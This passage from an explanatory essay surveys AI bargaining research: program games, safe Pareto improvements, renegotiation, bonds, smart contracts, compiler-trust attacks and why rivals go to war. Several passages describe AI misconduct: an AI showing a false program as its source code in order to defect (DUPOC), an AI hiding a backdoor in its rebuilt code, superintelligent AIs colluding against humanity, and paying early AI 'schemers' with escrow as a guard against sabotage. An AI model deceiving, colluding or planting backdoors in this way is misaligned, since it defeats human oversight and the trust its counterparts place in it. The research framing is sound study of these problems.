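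A principal may even avoid information that would prevent a clash. If Alice has registered her champion on a server where Bob can read it before submitting his own, looking would let him choose a compatible demand. But Alice can anticipate this and write a champion that demands more if Bob has looked, because if he looks, he probably intends to adapt. Bob then has to choose between looking, which avoids conflict but gets him a worse deal, and committing blindly.

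DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, builds these choices into a general model. Ordinary program games begin when the players submit their programs. This model also covers the period before, when each agent can:

- commit to a program, or to limits on which programs it will use
- open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

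Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they commit to incompatible demands, they carry out whatever they had planned for a failure, such as walking away or fighting.

An agent might close its communication channels so that the other agent gains nothing by committing early. If Alice can't hear about Bob's demand, it can't influence her. But Bob may be doing the same thing, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

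The model assumes only two agents, with fully credible commitments and no private information. It doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium, because agents that avoid learning about each other have no obvious way to predict each other's programs accurately. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if the stakes were much lower then. The folk theorems describe which outcomes would be stable if the agents' expectations were correct, whereas this model is meant to cover cases where those expectations are wrong.

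Sealed, simultaneous submission stops part of the race. Neither principal can read the other's champion and write a reply to it, so submitting early has no advantage and both can think until the deadline. But sealing also hides incompatible demands, and if both sides demand 60, both still get nothing.

A principal could also try to start the race outside the arena. Row might publish its champion's text with proof that it has submitted that text. The arena can weaken such proofs by letting principals secretly replace their champions until the deadline, because the text Row shows early may then not be the one that runs. Secret replacement doesn't help if Row has bound itself some other way, such as by passing a law against accepting less than 60 or by handing the negotiation to a successor whose only goal is to hold to that limit.

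Simultaneous submission also does not prevent exploitation once the champions read each other's programs. A champion that adapts to the other's program is in the same position as a principal who looked at the server before submitting.

### Disputes over which arena to use

Before the principals submit programs, they have to agree on an arena. Suppose Row proposes an arena that settles incompatible demands in proportion to each side's military strength, while Column proposes one that divides everything equally. If both know who is stronger, they know whom each rule favours, and choosing an arena becomes another version of dividing 100. They could toss a coin to choose between the arenas, but the principal with the stronger outside position might refuse that too.

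Some differences between arenas shouldn't matter much. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that players will probably expect each other to bargain the same way whichever formal language they write their programs in. It also argues that neither side has a clear reason to fight over the rule for picking one deal from a set both accept, if players can reach any deal available under one rule by submitting different programs under another.

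*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies when players can rank one game above another without predicting how they would play either. Players can rank one arena above another this way if the only difference is that failed negotiations do less harm in the first, and if the champions would behave the same way in both. They cannot rank Row's and Column's proposals this way, because each would leave one side worse off.

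### Making conflict less harmful

A change that makes failure less harmful can benefit everyone even if they never agree on how to divide anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call such a change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). They imagine players who trust their representatives to bargain well but cannot predict what the representatives will do. If Γ is the original game, Γˢ is a modified game, and Π(Γ) is whatever outcome the representatives would reach in Γ, then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

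*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player *i*, with certainty.

Here *u*ᵢ is the original player's own payoff, even if the representatives pursue something else. The improvement is safe because it holds with certainty. Being better off on average isn't enough, because the players may have no idea how likely each outcome is.

In the main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, each side raises an army, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Either side could leave its army at home and send only its leader to make the demand, but the other could then invade, so neither does this unilaterally.

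Under the SPI, both countries instruct their commissions to use no armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions must act on under the new instructions | Countries' real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
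| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second and third columns are identical, so the commissions have the same reasons to demand or refrain as before. The outcome changes only if they would have gone to war, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −5. If the chance of war was 10%, each country gains 0.6 on average. Neither country has to estimate that chance or say who deserves the desert.

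Each country must make its new instructions conditional on the other's, as exact-match champions like *M* can. If Bobbesia gave up its army unconditionally, Aliceland could invade.

The argument depends on the commissions treating a harmless clash as seriously as a real war. If they acted on the real payoffs in the last column, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would then always get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have won 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that representatives never choose an action if some alternative is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

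A simulated war could serve the same purpose. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, they agree that the first would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 10 to the second. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 70 and 30. Another version is a *surrogate goal*. A principal gives its champion a goal that the principal doesn't care about, so that anyone who threatens the champion will threaten that goal instead of the principal's real ones. If the champion responds to these threats as it would to threats against the real goals, the threatener loses nothing by switching targets, but carrying out the threat doesn't harm the principal.

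### Payments and outside bets

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments can make conflict less harmful, even though players sometimes cannot make it harmless without changing the incentives to avoid it. In their version of Chicken, Column has a third move, conceding, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Without a payment, Column would never concede, because swerving always gives Column more. But no other outcome gives the players a total as high as 8, so conceding is useful if Row can pay Column part of it.

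Each player writes "dare" or "swerve", and both commit to an agreed plan for each combination. If Row writes "dare" and Column writes "swerve", Column concedes and Row pays Column 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they draw lots so that they crash 5 times in 12 and swerve otherwise.

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
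| Row dares, Column swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which preserves the players' relative reasons to dare or swerve. Preserving them requires leaving some crashes in place, because each player would dare more often if daring stopped being dangerous. With these numbers, −2 is the best crash payoff that a plan of this kind can provide if it treats the players equally.

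If Column can't concede, the players could sell an outsider a bet that both will write "dare". In the original table, the payoffs total −18 after a crash and 6 otherwise. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will pay the outsider 24 instead of crashing, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the bet pays out one time in 36 and is worth ⅔ on average. Selling it in advance at that price raises the players' average total from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. The players don't have to agree on how likely both are to write "dare", but the outsider has to estimate it and must have no influence over what they write.

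Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for SPIs in 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Adding payments to plans like the one for Chicken made SPIs substantially larger and more common, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder, because an SPI that pays one player more pays the other less.

### When self-interested principals would agree

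An SPI leaves everyone better off if they all adopt it and otherwise bargain as before, but each principal won't necessarily want to adopt it. If war becomes harmless, a principal may demand more than it otherwise would. The other side can foresee this and refuse to take part. The principals may also insist on different SPIs. In a summary of its later work, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI, adds that an agent might opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

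DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study principals who choose champions purely for their own benefit. Their solution uses *renegotiation*, which works roughly like this:

```
if the other champion does not renegotiate:
    bargain as originally planned
otherwise:
    bargain as originally planned
    if this leads to conflict, and both champions accept
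    some outcome that is better for both:
        choose that outcome instead
```

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a future system's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then struggle for control without the doomsday device.

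Principals might propose different replacements for conflict, so each champion can submit a set of outcomes it would accept, and that set may depend on what the other champion would accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct programs that guarantee each principal an outcome at least as good as the efficient deal it likes least. A deal is efficient if nobody can improve on it without hurting someone else. Suppose a territory is worth 100 and each side would lose 50 in a war over it. Either side's worst outcome under an efficient deal is 0, when the other gets the whole territory, so renegotiation guarantees each side at least 0 instead of −50.

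A principal can safely offer this because the replacement is no better for the opponent than complete surrender, so the opponent gains nothing by provoking a conflict to get it. If Row offered more, Column might make an extreme demand, knowing that it had a comfortable outcome to fall back on. But such a cautious offer may not achieve much. When both champions demand 60 out of 100 and failure carries no penalty, the principals already get 0, so the guarantee doesn't help them.

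The result holds only if principals choose their champions independently, know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, and trust each champion to carry out its commitments. Each principal must also be able to check how the other's champion would have bargained in different circumstances, or they can't tell whether it has raised its demands. A sealed arena with readable champions could keep the choices independent and allow much of this checking.

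Finally, a principal must not expect its willingness to renegotiate to make opponents who refuse to renegotiate bargain harder. DiGiovanni argues that it would not, because bargaining harder would disqualify those opponents from the better fallback. But opponents might respond simply to whether a champion renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni also reports that one algorithm in the 2025 paper needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

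Researchers haven't settled how to define unchanged demands either. Suppose Row demands 60 whether or not Column takes part in an SPI, but would have demanded only 50 had it known in advance that Column wouldn't. Row's demand is unchanged under a definition based on whether Column actually takes part, but not under one based on whether Row expected it to. Column may care about the second definition, because hoping for an SPI has made Row more demanding.

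### The Center on Long-Term Risk's work in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk worked on several of these problems in 2026. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), it held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make SPIs more likely, and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April. It then reported initial tests of whether language models would make commitments that rule out SPIs, and began building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs. It also planned an online course for August, partly because too few people were working on the agenda.

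DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that hasty commitments could prevent it. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but if no human could be reached during a conflict, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for that case. The agenda presents the basic idea with more confidence than its account of when parties would adopt it, and much of the planned work concerns those conditions.

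The theoretical case for SPIs also has a gap, which Oesterheld has pointed out. In the desert example, both countries do at least as well with the new instructions as with the old ones, but the definition doesn't rule out that one of them might do better still with a third set. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by defining SPIs for every program that the principals might have used.

### Agreeing on a fair split

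Safe Pareto improvements reduce what principals lose when they disagree, but don't specify how to divide 100. An equal split seems obvious when both sides are in the same position, but reasonable rules can give different splits when they aren't.

Suppose Row values every unit up to 100, but Column has no use for more than 50. John Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for, which is 100 for Row and 50 for Column, so Row gets about 67 and Column about 33. If Row's champion follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Column's follows Nash's, their demands of 67 and 50 add up to 117 and both get nothing, even though each champion asks only for what a recognised standard of fairness allows.

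Renegotiation would only partly help here. Row gets at least 50 in every efficient deal, because Column can't use more than the other 50. In Column's worst efficient deal, it gets nothing. Renegotiation therefore guarantees 50 to Row and 0 to Column, and leaves the remaining 50 in dispute. The principals could negotiate over which fairness rule or SPI to use, but each choice favours one of them, and no known procedure ensures that two self-interested principals will make the same choice.

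## What makes parties obey the verdict

The theorems, tournaments and experiments all assumed that the parties would obey the verdict. In most real arenas, the verdict would only be an instruction. Traders told to ship their goods would still have them and would do better by keeping them.

Nisan Stiennon put the objection in a comment that appears in *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about how AI systems might prove their commitments to each other. An AI writes DUPOC, the champion that defects unless it can prove that the other side will cooperate. It shows DUPOC to a second AI and claims that this is its own source code. The second AI cooperates, and the first defects. The second AI may have reasoned correctly about DUPOC, but DUPOC never controlled the first AI's action.

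An arena rules out part of this trick, because it runs the same text the other champion reads. But once the verdict is that both principals should cooperate, they face the original prisoner's dilemma again, with "obey" and "defy" in place of "cooperate" and "defect". An order to defect needs no enforcement, since the principal would defect anyway. A remedy therefore has to offset the 2 points a principal can gain by defying an order to cooperate.

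### Can the parties learn who will obey?

The commenter who proposed the arena first replied that the argument assumed a legitimate negotiation. Their later, stronger reply was that whether a principal will follow a verdict is a fact that others can learn like any other. Greater intelligence should make this easier. All sides gain if they can rely on verdicts, so they have reason to share the evidence that makes this possible. A party might still want to lie about whether it will obey, but that would create another wasteful conflict, which the parties could also negotiate away.

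Reliable verdicts would be valuable, but as with promises to cooperate, a principal that intends to cheat has as much reason to seem trustworthy as an honest one. The reply therefore assumes that a principal that will defy the verdict finds some evidence of trustworthiness much harder to produce than one that will obey it.

A participant in a related discussion doubted that such evidence could exist, arguing that a superintelligent AI able to prove that it always cooperates could also fake the proof. Nobody can fake a valid proof about a known program, but an AI can lie about whether that program controls it, as in Stiennon's example. Stiennon thought an AI might prove that the program controls it with a combination of protected hardware and audits of the factories that made its chips.

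Negotiating away the incentive to lie doesn't solve the problem either, because the parties would also have to obey their agreement to be honest about obeying the verdict. At some point, they need something that holds even if one of them later changes its mind, such as property they have already handed over.

### Giving the arena control of the assets

The most direct remedy is to let the arena carry out the verdict itself. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities and publishes the system's source code. If the system controls the charity's bank account, its output is a payment, and the charity doesn't separately decide whether to obey it.

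Two principals can do something similar with a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers digital money on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain. Each principal deposits its money, and the contract pays it out according to the verdict. The contract can be written to return a deposit if the other side misses the deadline, so that neither takes a risk by depositing first.

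Each principal has to check that the contract controls everything the verdict covers and that the other side can't get its deposit back early. But many promises concern things no contract can hold, such as future work or keeping a secret. Even a sale of ordinary goods is a problem, because no computer program can rigorously determine whether a physical item reached the buyer, as Schwartzbach (2020) points out in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*. If the traders store their goods in a warehouse, someone still has to inspect them.

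The holder can also steal the assets. Darknet markets, which sell illegal goods anonymously, usually hold the buyer's payment until the trade is complete. Schwartzbach notes that hackers have emptied several prominent markets of the money they held. In other cases the operators took the money themselves and closed the market.

Holding assets for a long time can help when nobody can yet judge whether a party has kept its promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AI systems that help make later AIs safe, even if the systems have goals of their own. The payment would be a donation to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people can judge whether the AI cooperated. The delay protects humans from paying for sabotage, but it requires the AI to trust that people will judge it fairly and release the money, perhaps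 long after they have stopped needing its help.

### Bonds that a disobedient party loses

If the arena can't control the action itself, each principal can deposit a bond and forfeit it for disobeying. Defying an order to cooperate gains at most 2, so the bond removes the temptation if

chance of detection × bond ≥ 2.

If detection is certain, a bond of 2 is enough. If the chance of detection is 0.8, the bond must be at least 2.5. With any larger bond, obeying is better for Row whether or not it expects Column to obey.

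Mistaken findings of disobedience increase the bond required and reduce the payoff from obeying. Suppose the arena also takes the bond from an obedient principal with probability 0.1. Disobedience then raises the chance of losing the bond by only 0.7, so the bond must be at least 2/0.7, or about 2.86. An obedient principal loses about 0.29 on average, which reduces its payoff from 3 to 2.71. If obedient and disobedient principals are equally likely to lose their bonds, no bond is large enough to deter disobedience.

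*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) studies the general case, in which a mechanism receives only a signal about what the players did. Payments can create any desired set of incentives only if the signal in effect reveals everything that happened. A less informative signal may be enough to secure one particular behaviour, as in the example above. Schwartzbach also proves that the largest penalty must grow in proportion to the margin of safety. At a detection rate of 0.8, a bond of 2.5 leaves Row no better or worse off on average for disobeying, and the bond must rise to 3.75 to leave Row 1 point worse off.

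These calculations assume that money can make up for anything at stake. A principal that cares about something money can't buy may willingly give up its bond. The bond also has to cover the most a principal could ever gain by cheating, and a bond of 2.5 won't stop one that could gain 50. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work poorly when a few opportunities are worth far more than the rest, and they cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss. They nevertheless found that most deployed systems relied on monitoring and penalties, because proving in advance that a program would run correctly still took a lot of computation. In 2023, such proofs made even small neural networks run 10 to 20 times slower.

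### Who decides whether a party obeyed

A digital file is easy to check. The seller can give the contract a hash of the file in advance. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018), the buyer and seller each make a deposit. If the buyer complains, the contract uses the hash to decide who is right and returns only that party's deposit.

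For physical goods and services, Schwartzbach's 2020 contract uses an arbiter, but only if there is a dispute:

1. The buyer deposits the price, *x*, and the seller is supposed to deliver the item.
2. A buyer who says that nothing arrived must bet an amount λ on winning the dispute.
3. If the seller doesn't respond, the buyer gets back both the price and the bet.
4. If the seller matches the bet, both submit evidence to the arbiter. The winner gets *x* + λ, and the remaining λ pays the arbiter.

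Let γ be the probability that the arbiter decides for the wrong side. A seller who did not deliver gains *x*γ − λ(1 − γ) on average by fighting the dispute, so the bet must be large enough to make this negative. An honest seller gains *x*(1 − γ) − λγ, so the bet must be small enough to keep this positive. Both conditions hold if

*x*γ/(1 − γ) < λ < *x*(1 − γ)/γ.

The table shows the acceptable bets for an item that costs 100.

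| Arbiter's error rate | Bet must be above | Bet must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 25 | 400 |
| 40% | 66.7 | 150 |
| 50% | no bet works | no bet works |

Because of the upper limit, a larger bond isn't always better. If the arbiter errs 20% of the time and the bet is 500, an honest seller who fights the dispute loses 20 on average, and so gives in to a lying buyer. When the error rate reaches one half, no bond size works. Schwartzbach proves that changing what the winner and loser receive can't remove this limit. The parties therefore have to be confident that the arbiter is right more than half the time in their kind of dispute, even when one side has prepared false evidence.

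### Expecting to deal again

Principals who will meet repeatedly can punish disobedience without a bond. Suppose that both obey until one of them defies a verdict, after which they defect forever. Let δ be the weight a principal gives to the next deal relative to the current one. It falls if the principal is impatient or if the two might not meet again. Obeying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while defying once is worth 5 now and 1 in every later deal. Obeying is at least as good if

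3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. If the other side notices disobedience only 80% of the time, the required weight rises to 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation without an arena, for example by playing tit for tat. An arena can still help by making clear what each side was supposed to do. In a complicated bargain, one side may sincerely think it kept its word while the other thinks it was cheated. A published verdict settles what counts as a breach, although each party must still be able to see what the other did.

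Each principal has to know that the other values the future enough, and this is hard to observe. If both know which deal will be the last, neither has a reason to obey in it. They can foresee this in the deal before, so they have no reason to obey there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. One unusually large deal can also end cooperation. If δ is 0.8, the prospect of future deals can secure a single deal with payoffs up to 4 times as large as usual.

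The commenter who sided with Hotz imagined such a sequence among ten superintelligent AIs. They unite against humanity and promise never to betray each other. Nine of them then turn on the tenth because its goals differ from theirs, promise again to stop there, and repeat the process. An eliminated AI cannot punish the others in the next round. Some of the nine might refuse to attack because they could be next, but refusing only helps if enough others refuse too.

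### Outside sanctions

Courts, professional bodies and trading partners can punish disobedience with fines, lawsuits or exclusion from future business. The required penalty is calculated as for a bond, but the calculation must also include the chance that the punisher fails to collect. If a breach is detected 80% of the time and the punisher collects half the time, the penalty must be at least 5. The parties need to know that the punisher can detect a breach, has the power to act and will want to.

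Sanctions are harder to apply when the parties are anonymous, as they often are on blockchains. Schwartzbach suggests using a blockchain that lets courts reveal the identity of someone who trades in illegal goods while everyone else stays anonymous. Disputes between parties that no court can overpower are a harder case. In the discussion of the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate, the objection to the arena was that rival superintelligent AIs dividing up the universe would have no neutral party to punish a defector.

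### Building a successor together

Some online discussions suggest that two AIs could instead build a new machine to act for both of them. They would agree on its program, build it at a site that both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. Neither would have to prove that it is honest or rational, because neither would make any more decisions. People could do this too, by programming a robot together and leaving it everything they own. Company mergers are a much looser version of this.

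Asked for a model simple enough to program, one participant described a service that builds a machine from each program the players submit. If both players submit the same text, the service builds only one machine. Each player then chooses whether to hand over its resources, and the machine plays for those who do. The agreed program cooperates if everyone has handed over their resources and otherwise defects. The payoffs are then the same as with the traders' mediator, so it is an equilibrium for both players to hand over their resources, and the program protects whoever does so first.

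A related proposal keeps the parties separate. Each AI rebuilds itself from scratch while the other watches, so that each knows what program the other is running. To avoid being bound first, each new version can behave exactly like the old one until it has confirmed that the other AI has also rebuilt itself, and only then become bound by the agreement.

Both methods require the parties to check what the new machine runs and whether its makers have kept anything back. A principal with a hidden reserve could wait for the joint machine to disarm its rival, then attack. Privileges and obligations that involve outsiders may also be impossible to transfer. *Proof of Collusion* raises the possibility that an AI could hide a backdoor in its own rebuilt code that would activate only in specific circumstances and that no feasible amount of computing would reveal. The essay suggests letting the other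 AI retrain the rebuilt one in encrypted form, which might remove the backdoor without exposing how the rebuilt AI works. The essay calls its arguments incomplete, and a reader replied that proving such properties of neural networks would be extremely hard.

### Is the inspected program the one that runs?

All the remedies that use a machine require the parties to know what it is running. Reading the source code is not enough, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a lecture. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how to corrupt a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code:

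1. Change the compiler so that, when it translates Unix's login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Change it again so that, when it translates a clean copy of its own source code, it puts both changes back in.
3. Translate this corrupted compiler once and install the result.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but each new version of the compiler will still contain the changes. In an arena, a similar compiler could recognise the arena's source code and add an instruction to report "cooperate" to Row whatever its champion chose. Thompson added that the same attack could use any program that handles other programs, including the microcode inside a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

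David A. Wheeler developed a test for corrupted compilers and proved it correct under stated assumptions in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*. In the simplest case, a tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the final result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain a corruption that affects this test. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

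The method, described in Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, suits rivals because each can run the test with a compiler it chooses and doesn't have to trust the other's. But passing the test only means that the source code accurately describes the compiler, so someone still has to check the source for malicious instructions. The result also applies to only one version. Wheeler explained in a mailing-list message that an attacker could put malicious code into one version's source, wait for the victim to compile it, and then send a clean version, and the victim's compiler would stay corrupted.

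Hardware is harder to check because nobody can compare two chips as easily as two files. According to Wheeler, companies that license parts of a chip's design often forbid the chip's designers and manufacturers from knowing exactly what those parts contain. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed in 2016 that a single employee at a chip factory could sabotage a processor, possibly by adding only one logic gate. X-ray methods that map a chip without destroying it may eventually help. Until then, rivals can reduce the risk by running the arena on several kinds of chip from different makers and accepting a verdict only if all the chips produce it.

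### Tampering with messages and bribing the adjudicator

Even a correct verdict can cause trouble if only one principal receives it. Suppose Row receives its instructions to cooperate, but Column blocks its own and later claims they never arrived. Confirmations don't fully solve this, because any confirmation can also go missing.

A proposal from one online discussion would make the cutoff unpredictable. The two programs take turns sending each other encrypted ones and zeros, chosen partly at random, and each treats the other as a cooperator once it has received a set number of ones. A principal can block the connection but can't read the messages. To cheat, the principal would have to cut the connection after one program has reached the number and before the other has. Raising the number lowers the principal's chance of guessing the right moment.

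A principal may also pay whoever runs the arena. Blockchains avoid relying on one operator, but some computer must still choose which transactions go into each new block of the record. The computers that do this are called miners on some blockchains and validators on Ethereum. Sun and colleagues describe how they can read other people's pending trades and insert their own just before them.

*Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) describes how a party can bribe miners to avoid losing a deposit. Suppose Column has posted a $2.5 million deposit, which goes to Row if Row's claim enters the record before a deadline and otherwise returns to Column. After Row submits a valid claim, Column pays the miners to leave it out. If they will produce 100 blocks before the deadline and want $10,000 for each, the bribe costs $1 million and Column saves $1.5 million. A smart contract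 can take the bribe out of the deposit and pay it only if the attack succeeds, so the miners don't have to trust Column. A deadline 300 blocks away would raise the cost to $3 million and make the attack unprofitable. A single miner who refuses the bribe and produces a block in time can also defeat the attack.

An attacker can also target the blockchain as a whole. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built and tested contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators. One buys validators' votes for the briber's version of the record. Another pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the remaining voting power.

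Economists have studied when a contract can still work if its adjudicator can be corrupted. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, consider an architect and a builder who both know how well each has worked, although no outsider can tell. Their contract can make them report honestly by fining them if their reports disagree. They pay the fine to a third party because, if it destroyed something valuable instead, the two would later agree to cancel it. The danger is that the builder and the third party will arrange for the architect to pay a fine and then share it.

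Baliga and Sjöström show that a well-designed contract can prevent this if secret deals are no easier to enforce than the contract itself. The builder has to do something that triggers the fine and then rely on the third party to share the money. But the proceedings are private, so the third party can claim that there was no fine, and whoever enforces the secret deal can't tell whether that is true. The contract can also reward a participant for reporting a conspiracy. Public blockchains lack the protection of private proceedings, because everyone can see whether the miners left out Row's claim. A bribery contract can therefore check that they did what Column paid for, so the technology that enforces honest promises can also enforce bribes.

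### Parties who cannot communicate

The proposal becomes much more speculative in its most abstract form, where parties who can't communicate act on their own predictions of a shared computation. They can't exchange deposits, watch each other build a machine or punish a breach. In the online discussion of small shared contracts, one participant asked how anyone could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow the contract instead of laughing at a party that wasted its resources by following it. Parties who never interact also lack what the participant called "choke points", such as the moment when one side can examine the contract or program that the other has sent.

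The contract's defender replied that a party doesn't need to investigate a particular stranger. The shared computation can consider the whole class of agents that might follow it, estimate how many will, and choose an action that works well across all of them. Each party's role is to follow the result.

The payoffs show what this reply requires. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the agents a party might face follow the computation, and the rest always defect. If the computation chooses cooperation, each follower gets 3*f* on average. If it chooses defection, each gets 1. Cooperation is therefore better for followers when *f* is above one third. But a party that ignores the computation and defects while the other followers cooperate averages 1 + 4*f*, which is more than 3*f*. If half the agents follow, for example, a follower averages 1.5 and the defecting party averages 3.

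The computation's choice can therefore be good for the parties that follow it without giving any of them a reason to follow it. The reply works for parties that have already given the computation control and can't take it back. Nobody can inspect the parties, so everyone else has to predict which ones have done this.

The participant who raised the objection suggested a partial way around it. A powerful agent may once have been small and easy to understand. If it made a commitment then, another agent could see this and do its own part of the deal. The first agent, now much larger, could later confirm that the other had done so and carry out its side. This restores one point at which the parties can check each other, but the first agent must commit early, when it is most likely to choose badly. It must then keep the commitment after it has become too complicated for the other to understand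 and has already received what it wanted.

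## Disputes with very high stakes

Bonds, courts and the prospect of future deals deter cheating only if the cheater will still have something to lose afterward. In a war, or a race for a decisive technology, the party that breaks its word may become too strong for anyone to punish, and the party it cheats may not survive. States have faced this problem for centuries, and political scientists have closely studied why it leads to fighting.

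### Why rivals fight when a settlement would be cheaper

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce. Suppose two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than $30. In general, if the first state would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when the first state's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Fearon considers three reasons why rational states might still fail to settle: private information, an inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

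Each state knows things about its own army and resolve that the other doesn't. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies them. Talking may not help, because a state that would get better terms by seeming strong will say it is strong whether or not it is. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering". Sometimes a state would weaken itself by revealing the truth. In 1904 Russia was almost sure it could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by explaining its war plan, because the plan would then have been less likely to work.

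An arena can help with this problem, because champions could examine both sides' secrets and release only a settlement, although protected hardware may not be secure enough for something as valuable as a war plan. But better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and fought once it became confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. An arena that revealed his aims earlier might have led to war sooner. Private information also explains long wars poorly. Fighters usually learn each other's strength within a few years, but 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five.

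Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate the inability to commit. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

States face the same problem if attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose whichever state attacks first in the $100 dispute wins three times in four. Attacking first is worth $55, so each state must receive at least $55 to remain peaceful, but there is only $100 to divide. An arena could name a division that both prefer to war, but each would do better by attacking as soon as it heard the verdict. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. Even the leaders of 1914, who thought striking first was very important, had previously lived in peace with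 the same weapons. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation of war, because rivals can usually pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If a lottery gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, both prefer the lottery beforehand because it destroys nothing, but it is hard to get the loser to accept the result.

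### Verdicts that both sides prefer to obey

When nobody can enforce a verdict, each side will obey it only if it expects to do at least as well as by fighting. The verdict can make fighting more attractive to one side by revealing that the other is weak. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how a mediator who can only make recommendations can avoid this problem.

The following example uses their model. Two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each country is strong with probability 0.4 and otherwise weak, and only the country itself knows which. In a war between equals, each gets 40 on average. A strong country gets 60 against a weak one, which gets 20. A strong country that knows nothing about its opponent therefore expects

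0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52

from fighting, and refuses an equal split. Suppose both countries instead report their strength in private to an arbitrator who can enforce a decision. The arbitrator minimises the chance of war with this plan:

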